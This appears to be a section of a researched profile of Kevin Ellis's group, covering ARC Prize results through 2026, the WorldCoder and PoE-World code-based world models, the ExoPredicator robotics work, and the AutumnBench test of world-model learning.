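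The paper won the first-place paper award at ARC Prize 2024, a competition co-founded by Chollet and Mike Knoop that drew 1,430 teams. During the contest the best score on ARC rose from 33 to 55.5 percent, according to ARC Prize's announcement of the winners (2024). These scores are not directly comparable with the 56.75 percent, because contestants faced hidden puzzles and limits on computing power. *ARC Prize 2024* reported that all the top systems combined induction and transduction, and that the best entries using only one of them scored around 40 percent. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) presented their paper at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference.

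### ARC since then

The 2024 paper used the version of ARC now called ARC-AGI-1. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that leading models nearly match people on it. In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2. A team from Nvidia won that year's contest with a score of only 24 percent, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won with a score of 91.25 percent, using a system that runs offline, and three other teams passed 85 percent. Faisal (2026) reported this in *ARC Prize 2026* after the results came out on December 4. The 2024 system would probably do badly on these puzzles, so the gap between 56.75 and 91.25 percent understates the progress.

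Writing programs and testing them on the examples is still common among strong systems. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard. Several agents, all running the same general-purpose language model, write and test programs in separate workspaces. Another step then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Li and colleagues' induction model, by contrast, wrote each program in one go, with no chance to repair it. Frieder credits the score to many choices in design, training and engineering rather than to any single component.

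The systems that Nguyen and Trinh built are closer to the 2024 design. In one, a language model reasons at length and gives a direct answer, then writes a program that the system checks on the examples and uses for a second answer. In the 2024 design, programs came first. Together with better scheduling and some fine-tuning, this method raised the score on ARC-AGI-2 from 26.81 to 44.03 percent. A larger model with a tool for checking programs reached 56.67 percent.

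The value of synthetic puzzles is less certain in the newer work. The Nvidia team used them in its winning method in 2025. But when Nguyen and Trinh trained that team's model further on as many as 95,993 new synthetic puzzles, it did no better than with 1,920 real ones. The model had already learned from a large synthetic collection, so the result suggests diminishing returns rather than that such puzzles are useless.

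Some newer evidence also supports combining methods, but it is weak. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger combined the Nvidia team's model with a program-search system that has no neural network, and scored 31.53 percent. Nguyen and Trinh's runs of the Nvidia model alone averaged 28.96 percent, but repeated runs of such models had a standard deviation of about two points, so part of the gain could be luck.

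The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with interactive games that come without stated rules or goals. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on it with software that carries its reasoning from one move to the next, but 70.3 percent in the standard setup, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2 percent. The 2024 method can't be applied to these games unchanged, because it needs example pairs to check programs against, and an agent in ARC-AGI-3 has to gather its own evidence by acting. Frieder's agents do this by trying short sequences of moves and keeping files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts.

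## World models, the Cornell group and Ellis's public views, 2024 to 2026

The games in ARC-AGI-3 resemble a problem that Ellis's group took up in early 2024, in which an agent has to work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves. The agent needs a world model, which predicts how the environment changes, including in response to actions. It can then test plans in simulation before acting. Many world models are neural networks, which need large amounts of training data. In the Cornell work, a language model writes the world model as a program.

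### WorldCoder: one program, written and repaired

In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (2024), Tang, Key and Ellis had GPT-4 write a Python program with one part that returns the next state, given the current state and an action, and another that returns the reward. A separate planner chooses the moves by running the program, whereas earlier agents had typically asked a language model what to do at every step.

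The agent begins with about ten random actions and records the results. GPT-4 receives a sample of these records and writes a program to reproduce them. If the program gets some records wrong, GPT-4 uses the failures to debug the code. An algorithm called REx, which Tang, Ellis and others published the same year, picks the draft to repair next. It balances choosing drafts that already reproduce many of the records against trying drafts that have had few repairs. Once a program fits the records, the planner uses it to choose actions, and any outcome that contradicts the program triggers another round of repairs.

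An agent that has never received a reward could settle on a program that fits the records perfectly but in which no reward exists. So Tang and colleagues added a second condition, which they called optimism: according to the program, some sequence of actions must lead from the starting state to a reward. If the goal is "open the door with the key" and the agent has never found the key, the program might wrongly give a reward for touching the key. That would still send the planner toward the key, which the agent needs to reach anyway.

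Tang and colleagues proved that an agent of this kind reaches its goal within

D × (K + 1) actions.

D is the most actions the agent could need to get from one state to another by the shortest route. K is the size of the largest set of observations in which, for each observation, some program explains all the others but gets that one wrong. Each plan takes at most D actions to either succeed or contradict the agent's current program, and at most K plans can end in a contradiction. If D were 20 and K were 30, for example, the limit would be 20 × 31 = 620 actions, counting the final plan that succeeds. The proof assumes a perfect planner, an environment without randomness, and a language model that always finds a program meeting both conditions. The last assumption is a strong one because finding the program is the hard part.

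The first test was Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent built a usable model from its first 50 actions and could then solve basic levels. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. ReAct, a method in which the language model reasons before each move, solved only 15 percent of the basic levels. GPT-4's existing knowledge of Sokoban almost certainly helped, so the researchers added teleportation gates that stop working when a box blocks them. The agent learned to use the gates too. Building the model cost about $15 in language-model use, and further play added nothing to that. Levels with five or more boxes were still too hard, which Tang and colleagues blamed on the planner.

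Optimism made little difference in Sokoban, where rewards are frequent, but without it the agent earned no reward in AlfWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The AlfWorld planner also had some help from a hand-designed bonus for actions and states whose descriptions shared words with the goal.

Programs had served as world models before WorldCoder. A 2021 paper by Richard Evans, Ellis and colleagues learned them from observations, but it and similar work used small domain-specific languages. WorldCoder used Python instead and replaced elaborate search algorithms with a language model. It still required a deterministic environment and a tidy list of objects as input. The agent could edit an old program to suit a new environment, but it had no library learning.

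### PoE-World: many small programs

A single program becomes harder to find and to repair as it grows. WorldCoder also counts a prediction as simply right or wrong, which doesn't suit a video game where no program of manageable size will get every movement exactly right. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, split the world model into hundreds of small programs, or "experts", that each describe one regularity. The system multiplies their predictions:

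p(next | history) ∝ ∏ᵢ pᵢ(next | history)^θᵢ

Here "next" is the next observation, "history" is everything observed and done so far, pᵢ is program i's prediction, and θᵢ is that program's weight.

In one of the paper's rules, a player who touches a skull dies. In another, a player who presses LEFT while on a platform gets a horizontal velocity of −2. The skull rule has nothing to do with velocity, so it gives every velocity the same probability, which has no effect on the product once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The LEFT rule likewise has no effect on whether the player dies. If a player on a platform presses LEFT while touching a skull, the product therefore contains both predictions, though neither rule refers to the other.

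The weights matter when rules conflict. Each program gives a definite answer, and the system adds some noise so that no alternative is impossible. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the velocity can only be −2 or 0. The LEFT rule gives these values probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and has a weight of 2. A faulty rule gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and has a weight of 1. Then −2 scores 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.081, and 0 scores 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.009, so the combined model gives −2 a probability of 90 percent. If the faulty rule's weight fell to zero, that probability would rise to about 99 percent.

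A language model writes the small programs from short stretches of play. An optimizer then sets the programs' weights to make the recorded play as probable as possible. The system deletes programs whose weights are too low, so it can remove a bad rule without rewriting the rest of the model. It also learns hard constraints that rule out physically impossible scenes.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player scores no points until it collects a key. The system started each game with a demonstration lasting less than a minute, and the one for Montezuma's Revenge never reached the key. The researchers also made altered versions of the games with more objects in new arrangements, and gave no demonstrations for these. PPO, in the table, is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

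| Agent | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World with planner | −12.33 | −13.67 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder with planner | −17.00 | −19.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model choosing moves (ReAct) | −20.00 | −20.67 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO after 100,000 steps | −21.00 | −18.66 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO after 20 million steps | 17.00 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Random moves | −20.67 | −20.00 | 0 | 0 |

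The Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, so PoE-World still lost, though by less than the other agents that had little training. It and WorldCoder had at most 3,000 steps of practice. The result on Montezuma's Revenge is more impressive, because no other agent scored at all. But the score of 100 makes the agent look more reliable than it was. In a separate test, its planning succeeded in five of nine attempts on the original game and four of nine on the altered one. Without the hard constraints, it succeeded twice on each.

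PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge had more than 4,000 lines of code, while WorldCoder's had fewer than 100. In WorldCoder's version, the player could fly around the map and fire bullets that don't exist in the game. On random frames, PoE-World predicted the whole next observation correctly 31 percent of the time, against 10 percent for WorldCoder. This is good evidence that many small programs work better than one large one in these games, though two games are a small sample. Both systems also depend on software that detects the objects on the screen, and the researchers had to fix that software by hand for each game.

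An agent can also train inside a model like this. PPO normally needed a million steps to do better than random play, but only 200,000 after first training in PoE-World's simulation.

The approach has since spread well beyond Cornell. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes code as an increasingly prominent form of world model, with the advantage that people can inspect, rerun and check it separately from the language model. *Twin* (2026) credits WorldCoder with the core pattern of writing a program from experience, planning with it and repairing it when it fails. Nicola Dainese and colleagues published a similar method the same year as WorldCoder. *Twin* applies the pattern to games with hidden controls and goals, but separates WorldCoder's two conditions by requiring the program to match every observed transition before the agent may act on it, and using optimism only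 to guide planning and the search for goals.

### Abstract models for robots

PoE-World was a spotlight paper at NeurIPS in 2025. In their slides for the conference, Piriyakulkij and colleagues acknowledged that planning is hard with a model that tracks every small movement, and concluded that such models need abstraction. Two robotics projects led by Yichao Liang of the University of Cambridge had already taken up that problem.

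Liang, Kumar and colleagues (2024) developed VisualPredicator, a system that invents its own predicates, which are true-or-false statements about a scene, such as "the jug is under the tap". A robot can plan with a handful of these statements instead of raw images. The predicates combine symbolic code with neural networks, and the system learns them as the robot acts. Liang and colleagues assumed, however, that only the robot's actions change the world, and that these changes happen instantly.

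*ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) dropped that assumption. After a robot switches on a kettle, the water keeps heating while the robot does something else, such as chop vegetables. ExoPredicator describes such a process by the conditions that start it, the conditions that must continue to hold, its effect, and a probability distribution over the delay. The planner can then jump from one change to the next without simulating every moment in between.

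To learn a process, the system groups similar changes it has observed, and a language model proposes a few possible causes for each group. The system scores these proposals with the Bayesian rule from Ellis's earliest work. Without the language model's proposals, a single process could have as many as 2^50 candidates.

Liang and colleagues tested ExoPredicator in five simulated settings. The robot had built-in skills such as picking up and pouring, and learned from one or two tasks with one demonstration each. They then tested it on 50 new tasks with more objects and more complex goals. It solved nearly all the tasks that involved making coffee, toppling dominoes or steering a ball with fans, and more than 80 percent of those that involved boiling water or watering plants. VisualPredicator struggled on the same tasks even though the researchers supplied all the predicates it needed. In one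 of its failures, ExoPredicator learned that water spills when there is no jug under the tap, but not that it also spills when the jug is full.

### A test of world models, and the work with Basis

An agent can score well in a game by learning which moves earn points, without understanding how the game works. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which Ellis and Tenenbaum co-authored, introduced a more direct test of understanding called AutumnBench. The benchmark has 43 small grid worlds, including simple games and simulations of plant growth, with three tasks for each world, or 129 in all. The player first explores a world freely, with no goal or reward, and may reset it at any time. The player must then choose the missing part of a scene from six options, notice when a rule has changed, or reach a target arrangement.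 The score depends only on behavior, so the test works for people and for any kind of AI system.

The researchers tested 517 people and five AI models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. The human benchmark was near-perfect and scored higher than every model in every environment and on all three kinds of task, while the models often failed. More expensive models did steadily better in 25 of the environments but not in the other 18.

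The comparison favors people, though. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the "human" score was the 80th percentile of their results, which Warrier and colleagues chose because some participants made little effort. On a task marked right or wrong, the human score is therefore perfect if about five of the 20 succeed. Each model had only one attempt. All five models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about AI today.

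The findings about exploration may last longer. Resetting and waiting each made up about 12.5 percent of the different actions people tried, but together they made up less than 7 percent for every model. Claude never reset in 31 of the 43 environments. After a reset, people often repeated much of what they had just done, as an experimenter might to check a result or change one thing at a time. The models did this far less. They also tended to stick to rules they had inferred even when new observations contradicted those rules. Warrier and colleagues noted that they hadn't shown that resetting causes better learning.

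The benchmark came out of a collaboration with Basis, a research institute co-founded by Zenna Tavares. Tavares also has an MIT doctorate in cognitive science and statistics, according to his speaker biography at MIT Technology Review. He and Ellis had worked together on the 2024 ARC paper, and both are authors of *ExoPredicator*. AutumnBench's worlds are written in Autumn, a language that Tavares had developed with Ellis's two doctoral advisers and Ria Das.

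Much of this work belongs to Project MARA at Basis. In a job advertisement, Basis describes the project's aim as new foundations and technologies for modeling, abstraction and reasoning in AI. Warrier, a research trainee whom Tavares advises, describes the goal on her website as AI that can make everyday scientific discoveries through experiments and abstract reasoning. In *Emulating intuitive scientific discovery*, Basis describes work that Tavares leads. A related goal of this work is to recover the code of a video-game level from data. The system would start with a simulator that handles the physics and graphics, and have to discover how each device in the level works.

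### The group and its recognition

Piriyakulkij is one of Ellis's doctoral students, according to *Abstract Synthesis*, a podcast from the AI research lab Ndea. PoE-World grew out of his earlier work on how a learner can test hypotheses by choosing its own experiments. Other Cornell researchers who have published with Ellis include Hao Tang, a co-author of WorldCoder, PoE-World and *VisualPredicator*, and Wen-Ding Li and Simon Alford, who co-wrote the ARC paper, according to the computer science bibliography dblp. Kovačič, a Cornell undergraduate, works with Ellis on reorganizing existing code and on generating code for physical simulations. The work on reorganizing code led to a 2025 paper on refactoring whole codebases by designing libraries for them, a practical problem related to DreamCoder's library learning.

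Ellis was still an assistant professor in April 2026, when Ndea released an episode with him. The biography for his September 2025 Harvard talk, *Mental Programs in Humans and Machines*, lists several honors besides the ARC Prize paper award. He has received a CAREER award, the US National Science Foundation's grant for early-career faculty, and *Nature Communications* selected one of his papers as one of its best human behavior articles of the year. The biography doesn't identify the paper, and he has at least two in that journal: the 2022 linguistics study and a 2024 study, led by Joshua Rule, of how people learn rules. It also mentions coverage in *The New York Times* but doesn't name the article.

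### What Ellis has argued in public

In the abstract of the Harvard talk, Ellis writes that within tens of minutes of experimenting with a new appliance, web page or toy, people can use it for new purposes, make sense of similar devices and explain it to someone else. He wants AI systems that can do the same. In a joint podcast interview in April 2025, he and Tavares had similarly argued that AI should build abstract models from small amounts of data through active exploration, as people do.

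Most of his group's systems still do little of this. PoE-World learns mainly from a demonstration and doesn't try to explore efficiently. Piriyakulkij and colleagues suggested that if the world model is a program, exploring the world is like testing software, so techniques for finding bugs might help an agent choose its next experiment. They had not yet built a system that does this.

The Harvard abstract also repeats the conclusion of Ellis's 2023 study that language models alone can't explain how people reason. The recent success of language models on ARC doesn't refute this claim about people, because a model can solve a puzzle in a different way than a person would.

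Ellis said of code and neural networks that "neither strictly dominates the other" and that they have complementary roles in inductive reasoning. The ARC paper is his most direct evidence, and his group's other systems also combine the two. In WorldCoder, a neural network writes the program and ordinary code runs it. ExoPredicator's predicates are short Python functions that query a vision-language model, a neural network that handles both images and text, about what the robot sees. The PoE-World slides also include the caveat that not everything in the world divides neatly into objects, and that finer details will require more than symbols.

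The April 2026 episode was mainly about DreamCoder, which Ellis traced to the question of how people accumulate concepts. According to Ndea's notes, he also discussed treating natural language as a kind of program, using probabilistic programs to handle uncertainty, and building world models that do more than predict the next frame. AI safety, risk and regulation do not come up in those notes or in the Harvard abstract.
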